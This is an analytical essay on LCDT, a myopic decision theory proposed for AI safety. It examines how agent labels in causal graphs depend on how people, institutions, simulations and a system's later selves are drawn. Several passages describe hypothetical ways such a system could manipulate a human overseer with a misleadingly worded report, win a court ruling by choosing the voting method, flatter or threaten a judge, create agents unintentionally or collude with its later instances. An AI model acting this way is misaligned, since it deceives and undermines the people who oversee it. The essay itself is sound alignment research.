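|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| No blueprint | – | Decision | Utility |
| No correctness | Decision | Utility | – |

If the world began to measure temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In the full graph, this changes the rule for the blueprint but not the rule for the thermometer, which covers only how a blueprint becomes an instrument. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's rule changes, because it must also cover which instruments get made. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

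When the graph omits the blueprint, the designer's agency is still represented, and the label moves to the nearest remaining effect. That is enough to tell whether an agent is involved, but LCDT acts on particular arrows, so it also matters which variable has the label.

In the earlier door example, suppose the modeller leaves out the person but includes the door and the noise of an alarm that sounds when it opens. The person dislikes noise, so once the alarm is installed, they open the door less often when asked. In this graph, that is a change in the door's own rule, so the door becomes a decision. LCDT then deletes the arrow from the system's action to the door. With a 50:50 prior, the system expects the door to open with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77, whether it asks the person or presses the button. This removes its reason to manipulate the person, but also its reason to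 press the button.

### A person drawn as a mechanism

More detail can remove the label altogether. Suppose that an overseer reads an AI system's report on some new software and decides whether to sign off its release. To begin with, her signature releases the software to a small trial group, and she signs 90% of the time when the report is favourable. The company then changes the arrangement so that her signature releases the software to everyone. After hearing this, she signs only 40% of the time when the report is favourable. (The numbers are invented.)

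A modeller might draw her as one node, with an arrow from the report to her signature and another from her signature to user harm, which she wants to avoid. When the rule for harm changes, her rule for signing changes too. If her signature no longer affected the release, she would have no reason to respond to the change. The arrow from the rule for harm to her rule for signing is therefore a terminal edge, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels her signature a decision.

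Another modeller might draw her as a chain in which she reads, forms a belief and then signs or refuses. This graph also has a node for the notice that tells her who will receive the software. It makes the same predictions about her behaviour, but none of her rules changes:

| | Release to trial group | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **One node:** her rule for signing | Signs 90% of favourable reports | Signs 40% of favourable reports |
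| **Chain:** what the notice says | "Trial group" | "Everyone" |
| **Chain:** her rule for believing a favourably reported release is safe | 90% if the notice says "trial group", 40% if it says "everyone" | The same |
| **Chain:** her rule for signing | Signs if she believes the release is safe | The same |

In the chain, she learns about consequences from the value of an ordinary variable, the notice. Her rule for forming beliefs already covers both versions of the notice, so the rule doesn't need to change when the notice changes. An experimenter who holds the notice fixed and changes what her signature leads to will see no response.

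Only the rule for the notice changes, because the company keeps the notice accurate. An arrow counts as a terminal edge only if the variable stops responding once it has no effects. The company would update the notice even if nobody read it, so this arrow doesn't count. The algorithm therefore finds no decisions in the chain, just as it finds none in a row of falling dominoes.

The bandit program described earlier shows the same process in reverse. When Kenton and colleagues omitted its first-round payout from the graph, an influence that had passed through an ordinary variable became an arrow between rules. Their test finds an agent in the one-node drawing because the modeller has left out how the overseer learns about consequences.

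Splitting a person into parts doesn't always remove the label. If the modeller keeps the chain but leaves out the notice, at least one of the person's rules must change when she hears the news. She might require a stronger belief in the software's safety before signing, in which case her signature keeps its label. Or the news might change only her estimate of the release's risk. She would presumably change that estimate whether or not her signature mattered, so the change doesn't produce a terminal edge, and her signature loses its label.

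Shimi and Hubinger had warned about models like this in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT system that used the unlabelled chain would delete nothing, and could word its report to make the overseer believe whatever would get her to sign. In the discussion, Collman argued that it can't be acceptable for LCDT to influence an agent merely because its model represents the agent as a collection of parts that aren't agents.

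One reply to a similar worry elsewhere in the discussion was that the model should record when it splits an agent into parts, and still treat the whole agent as beyond the system's influence. One way to do this would be to label the agent's nodes as a group and delete the arrows that carry the system's influence into it. For the overseer, the group would contain reading, believing and signing. The system would then expect the wording of its report not to affect whether she signs.

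Abel and colleagues would point out that someone would have to draw a boundary around this group. Its exact position often wouldn't matter, though. Suppose the overseer keeps a notebook. LCDT would delete the arrow from the system to the notebook if the modeller put the notebook inside the group, and the arrow from the notebook to her reading if the modeller put it outside. Either way, the system could not plan to win her signature by tampering with her notes. But a boundary that was too tight would be a problem. If the group contained only her beliefs, the system could still plan to get a signature by swapping the form in front of her.

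A group label solves the problem only if somebody knows which nodes make up a person. In a learned model with thousands of nodes that follow fixed rules, the adaptation test would not help identify which nodes to group as an agent.

### People, vases and conveyor belts in one node

A model can also have too little detail. Holtman's node lumps people together with vases and conveyor belts. If the node counts as an agent's decision, an LCDT system in a warehouse can't plan to start a conveyor belt. If it doesn't, the system can plan to manipulate the workers.

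The adaptation test would probably label the whole node a decision, because its rule changes whenever a worker responds to new consequences. The goal-directedness score MEG could lead to a different conclusion. Suppose a worker chooses between two parcels and picks the right one 80% of the time. Like the mouse that finds the cheese equally often, the worker scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If the node combines this choice with 19 other two-valued variables unrelated to the worker's goal, the score for that goal is still 0.28 bits, but the maximum rises to 20. If a designer divided each score by its maximum to compare nodes of different sizes, the worker's score would fall from 28% to 1.4%.

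Splitting the node, as Holtman suggested, seems to give a clearly better drawing, because the split graph can represent everything the mixed node could and also lets the worker and the belt have different labels.

### Whether some drawings are better than others

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things that matter to the modeller, or things an agent could use to influence what matters. It should be clear how to measure and set both a variable and its rule. A variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no variable's value should logically exclude a value of another. These conditions favour splitting the warehouse node, because it is hard to say what it would mean to set a conveyor belt and a worker's decision in a single operation.

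The conditions give a less stable answer for the overseer. An experimenter can easily observe a signature but has no reliable way to measure a person's belief or set it directly, which is a reason to draw a human overseer as one node. If an AI system did the same job, researchers might be able to read and alter its internal activity, and the chain would become acceptable. The label would then depend on the researchers' instruments, even if both overseers responded to reports and consequences in the same way.

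Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide another criterion for choosing a frame, which is to prefer the one that best predicts or explains the system. This would rule out some empty attributions of agency. For example, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that any variable can be described as an agent that chooses optimally if its utility is the same whatever happens, but that description doesn't help predict what the variable will do.

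Predictive power doesn't clearly favour either drawing of the overseer. With the one-node drawing, an observer who knows that she wants to avoid harm can predict that she will be stricter about any riskier release, including kinds that nobody has tried. The chain requires a rule that covers every notice she might receive, so the one-node drawing is more useful to an observer with limited knowledge and computing power. But a system that could model her thinking in detail might predict her better with the chain. A more capable system would therefore have less need for the drawing that protects her, so a safety rule can't rely on predictive power alone to choose between the two.

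Modellers who agree about the facts may still disagree about what LCDT will do. In the earlier kite example, one modeller might draw the kite's existence as depending directly on whether the system burns it, and another as depending on whether its owner can still fly it. Collman noted that these drawings ought to be equivalent in the real world, but that they give different results once arrows are deleted. If the owner's options count as part of an agent, an LCDT system using the second drawing predicts that the kite will survive the fire.

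These criteria can rule out bad drawings, but they don't single out one that every designer must use. Rajcic and Søgaard reached a similar conclusion about goal-directedness. A designer can still choose a drawing that suits the rule's purpose. For LCDT, that means applying the agent label wherever lies, threats or promises would work on someone.

A cautious policy would keep any label that appears in at least one acceptable drawing and carry it over to more detailed drawings of the same thing. The overseer's signature would then keep its label when a modeller split her into a chain. To apply the policy, designers would need a way to match variables across drawings, a problem studied in causal abstraction. They would also have to accept some false alarms. For example, the thermometer would get a label because it is a decision in the graph without a blueprint.

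### What would settle the dispute

A theorem could settle the general question. It would need a precise definition of a frame and the conditions that an acceptable frame must meet, and it would prove either that all acceptable frames agree about which things are agents or that some disagree. The overseer looks like an example of disagreement, since both drawings predict her behaviour correctly but only one contains a decision. Anyone who thinks there is a single correct label therefore needs a condition that excludes the chain. That condition can't simply require that people be drawn as agents, because that would assume the answer.

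For a safety rule, it would be enough to know how often reasonable drawings disagree about people. LuValle and colleagues propose a statistic that could help, though they have not yet measured it. The researcher keeps the mechanism fixed, describes it with *n* different boundaries, and calculates:

*R* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *d*

Here *d* is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the result for one boundary and a chosen reference result. To adapt this to labels, *d* could be 0 when a drawing gives the expected label and 1 when it doesn't. If the overseer counted as an agent in eight out of ten drawings, she would score 0.8. A rock that counted as an agent in none of them would score 1 for the result "not an agent", so a high score shows only that the label is stable. LuValle and colleagues make a similar point about inert systems, which may look the same under every boundary.

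Researchers could test this in a simulated workplace where they already know which parts are people and which are devices. They would model the workplace at many levels of detail, apply the adaptation test and MEG to each model, and record which labels stayed the same. If the labels for people rarely changed while those for thermometers often did, designers could treat frame-dependence as a problem confined to borderline cases. If the labels for people changed as often as those for thermometers, designers would have to justify their choice of model before relying on either test.

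## Institutions and other agents made of agents

A modeller can split an overseer into parts that aren't agents, or combine several people into something larger. A model of a court might contain a node for each judge's vote, a node for the court's ruling, or both. The designer of an LCDT system has to decide whether the ruling needs its own agent label or whether labelling the judges is enough.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

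Some philosophers think that certain institutions are agents in their own right. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that if nobody can make sense of an institution's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity. Economists, for example, predict what a firm will do by assuming that it maximises profit, and theorists of international relations often treat states as players in a game.

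List's argument covers only some groups. Workers who go on strike act together, but List still counts each worker as the agent, and it isn't useful to ascribe a goal to the group of people who happen to be walking down a street. Members of a group agent may disagree, as long as the group as a whole behaves like something with beliefs and goals.

A group's conclusions can also differ from those of its members. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes three judges deciding whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess.

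| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the judges vote on the retrial itself, the court grants it by two votes to one. If they hold the same opinions but vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail and the court refuses the retrial.

A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different condition, so all three are against taking it. But for each condition, two of the three think the train meets it, so if the group votes on the conditions separately, it takes the train. Pettit argues that a group that sticks to such a procedure can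 have a mind of its own, since its conclusion follows from its other judgements and no member shares it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the objection that if a group is consistent only because each member intends to keep it so, the members' intentions explain its behaviour and there is no need for a group mind. The dispute continues in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026), which asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello.

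An LCDT designer can decide whether to label the court an agent without settling whether it has a mind. The label depends on whether a system could steer the court without steering any of the judges. In Pettit's example it could, because whoever chooses the voting method also chooses the outcome.

### Drawing a group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also set aside the question of minds. They count a group as a collective agent if an observer can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as one agent that rationally pursues a goal. To make this exact, they need a definition of an agent that applies to countries and people in the same way.

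Their definition tests a variable's decision rule against a goal and a standard of rationality. The standard specifies which decision rules a rational agent with that goal could adopt, given any setting of the other rules in the model. Under *best response*, the standard they mainly use, these are the rules with the highest expected utility. A variable is an agent with the goal if its actual rule is one the standard allows for every setting of the other rules.

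If the goal values every outcome equally, every rule is on the list, so even a rock is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its response to its direct causes differs between at least two settings of the other rules. This excludes the rock but not a firm that adjusts its price. It also still admits some odd cases, such as the company's notice in the overseer example. The rule for the notice changes whenever the company changes who will receive the software, so with a constant utility the notice would still count as a non-trivial agent.

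The next step is to relate a detailed model of the members to a coarser model of the group. The modeller decides which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for, and may leave some out. The modeller also needs a translation τ for the values of variables and a translation ω for changes to their rules. The coarse model is a valid *causal abstraction* if, for every change *y* that ω can translate:

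P(τ(detailed outcome) after *y*) = P(coarse outcome after ω(*y*))

Changing the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as first translating the change and then making it in the coarse model. The probabilities must also match when neither model is changed. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible setting of the coarse rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

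A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as a single node and that node is an agent. A modeller can use this criterion to check a claim such as "the company wants to expand" against a model of the people who work there.

### An actor and a critic

The clearest case is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning that pairs two programs. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility falls with the square of the difference between that prediction and the actual reward. The actor therefore aims for a high prediction, the critic aims for an accurate one, and neither aims for the reward itself.

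In an invented example, a robot can push a box or wait. The box moves with probability 0.7 if the robot pushes and 0.2 if it waits. At first, the robot gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the box has moved and 0.1 if it hasn't. The designers then swap the two reward probabilities.

| Reward is likely if the box | Expected reward for pushing | Expected reward for waiting | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
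| Has moved | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | Push |
| Has not moved | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | Wait |

Once the critic has learned the new expected rewards, the actor switches from pushing to waiting. If an experimenter held the critic's predictions fixed, the actor would keep pushing. By the adaptation test, therefore, the critic responds to the rule for rewards, while the actor responds only to the critic, and both count as agents with different goals.

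Together, the actor and critic behave as though they wanted the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and in which a single agent chooses actions to obtain reward, but they didn't show why this graph was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model and that its one decision is a best response to the reward under every setting of the other rules.

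A modeller who labels only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude from the usual test for incentives that the system has no incentive to control the box or the reward. Kenton and colleagues credit this worry to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The mistake arises because the critic's output affects its error through the prediction for the chosen action, and the path between them doesn't pass through the box or the reward. Yet the robot learns to push the box whenever that increases the reward. The coarse graph correctly shows an incentive to control both the box and the reward. Labelling both programs as agents also avoids the mistake, but the test was designed for a single agent, so it can't be applied to that graph.

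For LCDT, the same mistake would leave the robot's actions unlabelled. A nearby LCDT system could then plan to show the robot a false signal to trick it into pushing something, even though the critic was labelled.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The actor and critic fit the single-agent description exactly. To see how well larger groups fit, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen has a utility function of the form:

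U = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and the numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the total.

The researchers reduced the citizens' taste for pollution, *a*, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then calculated how much each country would pollute once no citizen could do better by voting differently, and tested whether a model with only the five countries as agents could predict this. They gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' tastes into changes in the countries' utilities. They compared its error on 500 new examples with that of a baseline that ignored the changes.

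They repeated this for three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. In median voting, the median vote wins. Under a random dictator, the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen determine the outcome.

| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the five-agent model | Five-agent model compared with the baseline |
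|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The same citizens with the same range of tastes thus form something close to a collective agent under two of these procedures but not the third. Whether an institution is an agent depends on how it makes decisions, so a designer would need to recheck its label if its procedure changed.

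The VCG result was partly guaranteed, because the sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility that the researchers gave each country. The five-agent description is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is better evidence, because nothing ensured that a country's median vote would follow a single utility function. But it comes from simple simulated citizens, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

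The random dictator fits badly because the country's goal changes with every draw. A country with one permanent dictator would fit the five-agent model perfectly, since its goal would always be that person's. The large baseline error also suggests that much of the outcome depended on who was picked, which no model of the country's usual goal could predict. Even so, whoever was picked would respond to a bribe or a threat, so the poor fit is a weak reason to leave the country's decision unlabelled, particularly if the graph has no nodes for its citizens.

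### Parts that never adapt

Developers of AI systems may also want to show that a set of parts does *not* form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems could combine into one agent with goals that none of them has alone. For example, debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, relies on the debaters being opponents. Its guarantees could fail if the debaters were in effect one agent with a goal other than arguing truthfully.

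Their Proposition 16 rules out a collective agent under certain conditions. Suppose that a coarse model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and that one of its nodes stands for a set of parts. The node isn't a non-trivial agent if:

- the rule for each of the parts stays the same however the other rules in the detailed model change
- the coarse model keeps all the information about the node's direct causes, so that different inputs never look the same.

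The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse rules. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some change to the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both cases, so they respond the same way to the same inputs. The coarse model preserves the differences between inputs, so the coarse node must also respond the same way in both cases. Its response therefore never changes, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

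Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply this to people, but it seems to have the awkward implication that putting a person's parts back together doesn't necessarily restore the agent label that splitting them removed. One modeller drew the overseer as a chain in which she read, formed a belief and signed according to fixed rules. Suppose another modeller merges these steps into one node but keeps the notice about who will receive the software as a separate input. By Proposition 16, the merged node isn't a non-trivial agent.

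The overseer counted as an agent in the earlier one-node drawing, which left out the notice. The proof also seems to require that the coarse graph keep every direct cause of the parts. The definition of an abstraction doesn't require this, and the actor-critic example depends on leaving out the critic. Without the notice, the merged node's rule changes, because the overseer approves fewer favourable reports when the release is to everyone. The rule also changes if the modeller puts the notice inside the group, because the notice's own rule isn't fixed.

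This suggests that a designer could look for people in a very detailed model by merging a cluster of nodes, leaving out the channels through which the cluster learns about consequences, and then running the adaptation test. It is also a reason not to leave a node unlabelled just because it satisfies the conditions of Proposition 16. An overseer made of fixed parts can satisfy those conditions and still approve a dangerous release after reading a misleading report. A group of language models with frozen parameters might also satisfy them, if the models received everything they learned about consequences as input.

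### A human and a robot with the same goal

The adaptation test can also produce the opposite error, treating separate agents as one. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human makes two decisions based on those preferences, and the robot makes two based on what it has seen the human do. All four decisions affect a single shared utility.

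Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they respond to, so it assigns all four to one agent. Kenton and colleagues think that the two-layer graph is correct but that the algorithm groups the decisions incorrectly. They suggest checking for loops, because two decision rules that respond to each other may belong to different agents, even when the agents have the same goal.

A causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether to merge them. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who share a utility and each choose 0 or 1:

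| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent chooses 1** | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents might also settle on 0 and 0, because neither can do better by switching alone. The single-agent model doesn't allow for 0 and 0, so it isn't a valid abstraction, and the two agents don't form a collective agent under best response.

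The result changes if each agent chooses its action assuming the other will adapt to it, which Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality*. Both agents then choose 1, and the single-agent model is valid. To reason this way, each agent needs to know which other nodes are agents and what they want, so the agents inside the model also have to solve a labelling problem.

Assigning the human's decisions to the wrong agent does no harm by itself under LCDT. An LCDT robot cuts its influence on every labelled decision except the one it is making, whichever agent it is assigned to, so the human is protected. But if a modeller then replaces the human and the robot with a single node, the robot would plan as though it were choosing for both. In the game above, it would choose 1 and assume that the human did the same. If the human chose 0, they would both get nothing.

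### Labelling the judges, the court or both

Pettit's court shows how the choice of labels changes what LCDT ignores. Suppose an AI system that assists the court has the goal of getting a retrial. It can write a brief that may change how the judges vote, and it can choose whether they vote on the retrial itself or on each ground separately. It might also aim to persuade one of the judges to recommend the system to other courts.

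| Which nodes have labels | Can it plan to win the ruling by persuading judges? | Can it plan to win the ruling by choosing how they vote? | Can it plan to win a judge's recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions only | No | Yes | No |
| Court's ruling only | No | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No |

If only the judges' decisions are labelled, LCDT deletes the arrows from the brief to their votes. It keeps the arrow from the voting method to the ruling because no labelled decision lies on that path. Given the opinions in Pettit's example, the system would have the judges vote on the retrial itself and achieve its goal without changing any judge's opinion.

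If only the ruling has a label, LCDT deletes the arrows into it from the votes and the voting method. The system then has no reason to interfere with the votes or the voting method to get a retrial. But it could still plan to influence the judges for other purposes, such as by flattering or threatening one of them into recommending the system.

The labels also affect what the system predicts. Suppose the judges vote on the retrial itself, and a strong brief would convince all three while a weak one would convince none. The system's prior probability of writing the strong brief is 0.3. With a label on the ruling alone, it predicts a retrial with probability 0.3. With labels on the judges alone, it might apply the prior to each judge separately, as though one could have read the strong brief and another the weak one. The probability of a majority for retrial is then 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or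 about 0.22. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* doesn't specify whether a system should apply its prior to each agent separately or to all of them together.

Labelling both the judges and the court as agents gives the most protection but leads to odd predictions. LCDT then deletes the arrows from the brief to the votes and from the votes to the ruling. The system could therefore predict that all three judges will vote for a retrial and that the court will refuse it. As with the burnt kite, the prediction can't come true, but the system might act on it when preparing for what happens after the ruling.

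Group labels also make the system less useful. If a railway company's sales count as the company's own decisions, an LCDT system can't plan to buy a ticket, even from an automated website. If only the company's staff are labelled, the system can plan to buy one, as long as no staff member has to approve the sale. A reasonable compromise would be to label the members of every institution, and to label the institution itself if the system could change its decision without influencing any of them. The court would get its own label if the system could influence the judges' voting method, but not if a fixed law set that method.

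## Copies, simulations and the system's own later choices

Shimi and Hubinger's main hope for LCDT involves an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Using it amounts to consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. If somebody asked Hugh whether a bridge was safe, he could ask one copy about the foundations and another about the wind, then combine their answers. HCH is meant to define what a sensible person would conclude with almost unlimited time and help.

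HCH is impractical to run directly, so an LCDT system would predict HCH's answer and give that as its own. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2021) offered LCDT as a proof of concept that a powerful system could do this without any motive to deceive. But predicting people this closely may require the system to simulate something very like them, and someone has to decide whether those simulations count as agents.

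### Why simulated people need labels

In the simplest version of the task, the system's answer and HCH's answer each have an arrow to a utility node that records whether the two match. No path leads from the system's answer to HCH, so LCDT deletes no arrows and its choices are as good as those of causal decision theory.

Agent labels matter when the system can alter its own model of HCH. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* explains that a system following causal decision theory might change the model so that HCH always gives the same answer, which would be easy to match. An LCDT system has no reason to do this, because the people in the model are labelled as agents, so the cut removes its influence on them.

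The cut leaves the arrows between those people in place, and HCH depends on those arrows because each copy uses the answers of others. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant, symmetric CDT, that also deletes the arrows between other agents' decisions. They rejected it because it would model HCH as though no copy thought it could influence another.

Shimi also distinguished the simulator's goals from those of the people it simulates. Hugh may plan years ahead, and the simulator has to model his plans to predict his answer, but their success isn't one of its goals. If Hugh were deceptive, a faithful simulator would give deceptive answers too, though it would have no reason to hide how it had reached them. Shimi was less confident than Hubinger that HCH would be honest.

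### Collman's dilemma

Suppose a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input. Collman argued that if the person's behaviour makes them an agent, the simulation must also be an agent, and that this argument applies almost as well to a close match. The system's designer can either label the simulation or leave it unlabelled, and both choices cause problems.

If the simulated people are labelled as agents, the system can't reason properly about adjusting its own simulation. As an invented example, suppose it can run the simulated people carefully or quickly. A careful run gives HCH's answer with probability 0.9 and a quick run with probability 0.6, but the quick run saves computing time worth 0.05. LCDT deletes the arrow from this choice to the simulated people's answers. With a 50:50 prior over the two kinds of run, it expects HCH's answer with probability 0.75 whichever it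 chooses, so it picks the quick run to save the time.

| | Careful run | Quick run |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Value according to LCDT | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The system chooses the quick run and loses 0.3 in accuracy to save 0.05 in computing time. Collman expected LCDT to make trades like this in general, accepting any amount of harm along paths through agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

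Not labelling the simulation as an agent fixes this example. But if the reason is that the simulation consists of many small parts, none of which is an agent, the same reasoning applies to the overseer drawn as a chain, whom an LCDT system was free to manipulate. Collman concluded that if an accurate simulation of HCH doesn't count as an agent, the test for agents must be too narrow.

As a possible way out, Collman suggested that a simulation may not have to match the person on every input. A program that only ever reports Hugh's opinion of one bridge could be a stored sentence that no threat or lie would change, so it can safely go without a label. A system that has to answer whatever people ask would need a much broader simulation, which would include how Hugh responds to new evidence and to people who want something from him. The more of this it reproduces, the weaker the case for treating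 it differently from Hugh.

### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger replied that the difficulty arises only if the system runs agents internally. Imitating an agent is harmless, because the system changes its own answer to match HCH's and never needs to change HCH's. When it builds its simulation, it will try to use only parts that aren't agents, because it sees no way to get results through agents.

Hubinger thought this could be an advantage, because simulating an agent this way seems safer than creating one, but acknowledged that it might be impossible to do efficiently. For example, a program can predict a chess player's first move from statistics about openings alone, but to predict the same player's fortieth move, in a position that nobody has reached before, it would probably have to search for good moves itself.

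Hubinger traced the problem to the system's own decision node, which stands for many separate computations. To manage them, the system must know how to divide the node into parts and which parts to label. Hubinger considered this a problem for every theory based on causal decision theory, and hoped that *finite factored sets*, a mathematical alternative to causal graphs, would help. Collman thought they might fix problems that come from how a model is drawn, but that this one was more fundamental.

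Shimi noticed that an LCDT system could still have a reason to improve its model of an agent if its task rewarded the improvement by some measure other than the agent's choices. In the example above, the developers could give credit for each computing step that the system spends on a simulated person. The careful run would then score better through a causal path that doesn't include anyone's decision. But the developers would have to choose the measure well, or the system might spend steps that didn't improve accuracy.

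### Agents that nobody meant to create

Collman accepted that an LCDT system won't aim to create agents, but pointed out that it might create them anyway. While improving its simulation, it may make many adjustments that make useful non-agents more useful, and some of these adjustments may also turn a non-agent into an agent.

For instance, a system might start with a large table of how Hugh answers different kinds of questions, then replace it with a short program that searches for the answer that best serves Hugh's aims. The program is smaller and handles new questions better. But because it chooses answers for their results, it may now pass the adaptation test.

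*Embedded Agency* (2019) had described the same hazard for any powerful reasoner. Its imaginary agent, Emmy, may start other optimisers as subroutines, deliberately or by accident, and these may pursue different aims from hers. She has to either avoid creating them or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals.

LCDT makes these precautions harder. If the system foresees that an adjustment might produce an agent, it still plans as though the adjustment had no effect on whether that agent exists or what it does. Collman thought that a system completely indifferent to influencing something could not reliably avoid creating it. In the post on prosaic alignment, evhub listed creating far-sighted agents among the problems that LCDT solves. LCDT does remove the motive, since the system gains nothing in its own calculation by creating a helper to manipulate people, but in Collman's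 case the system could create an agent without any motive to do so. In a comment on that post, Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it was meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful."

Hubinger didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT either, because specifying what an agent is takes so much information. He preferred to define a system's goal in terms of its own outputs, which requires a fixed boundary between the system and its surroundings. But he said the boundary should exclude other agents to prevent problems with successors and helpers, so his approach would still require identifying those agents.

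### A hierarchy of LCDT systems

Collman tentatively suggested letting LCDT systems influence some other LCDT systems. Each system would have a number and would delete its influence on every agent except LCDT systems with higher numbers. System 1 could then set up and adjust systems 2 and 3, while system 2 could adjust only system 3. Unlike the softer versions of LCDT that Shimi and Hubinger tried, this one distinguishes between kinds of agent.

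The numbering seems to block one obvious loophole, in which system 1 manipulates a person through system 2. The path would still end at a labelled human decision, so system 1 would delete the last arrow of that path. System 2 would also delete its own influence on the person. In the earlier example, a system could also choose the careful run, provided that its simulated people were LCDT systems with higher numbers. Hugh is not an LCDT system, and an accurate simulation of him wouldn't be one either, so the hierarchy would help more with the machinery around the simulation than with the simulation itself.

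It would also require labels that show which agents follow LCDT and what number each has, and a labelling mistake would allow one system to deceive another. Collman doubted that the idea worked and saw that it did not cover agents created by accident, which would have no number.

### Plans for a later self to finish

An LCDT system's own later choices are also labelled as agents, so it has no reason to modify itself or to leave its later self misleading notes. It may still start a plan that only its later self can finish. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the example of a paperclip factory, where the system might take the first step now because, under its prior, its later self will probably continue the work.

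Suppose, with invented numbers, that laying the foundations costs 1 and a finished factory is worth 10. The later self will finish the job with probability 0.9 if it finds foundations, and will do nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory values laying them at 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8. LCDT deletes the arrow from the foundations to the later self's choice. If *q* is the prior probability of laying the foundations, the system expects its later self to turn up for work with probability 0.9*q* whatever it does now, so the value of laying them is:

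10 × 0.9*q* − 1 = 9*q* − 1

With *q* = 0.5, this is 3.5, so the system starts building. With *q* = 0.05, it is −0.55, so the system leaves the site alone. The system starts building if it already gave a probability above one in nine to doing so.

Foundations stay in the ground without anyone's help, so they affect the outcome along a path that contains no agent. Iterated imitation had no such path, because the early answers could affect the final round only through other decisions.

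A commenter pointed out that designers could prevent such plans by fixing the prior so that the system expects to do nothing after its current decision. But a system with that prior would have no reason to think a problem through in steps. A system that expected to keep choosing much as it does now could think in steps, but it could also build factories. Shimi accepted this account but didn't know where the prior should come from.

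Treating the later self as fixed can also make the system careless with it. Collman imagined an LCDT system that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its later self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that developers would catch this in training, and that a system imitating HCH wouldn't do it because HCH wouldn't. Collman added that the choice might depend on how the causal diagram is drawn. If an arrow runs directly from deletion to the amount of free memory, deletion looks attractive. If the path runs through the memory that the later self occupies, and the modeller counts that memory as part of the agent, deletion seems to free nothing.

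### Forecasting one's own forecasts

In a recent proposal, Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, an AI system has to predict its own later choices. Arun considers systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon, and so have little reason to try hard on questions that take months to resolve. If developers want to know in August who will win a November election, they ask the model in August to predict its September forecast, in September to predict its October forecast, and in October to predict the result. They score each forecast against the next, and the last one against the result.

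At every step except the last, an LCDT system imitates its later self. Because of the cut, it has no reason to choose an August forecast for its effect on the September one. Arun mentions that a system might collude with its later instances to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious the risk is.

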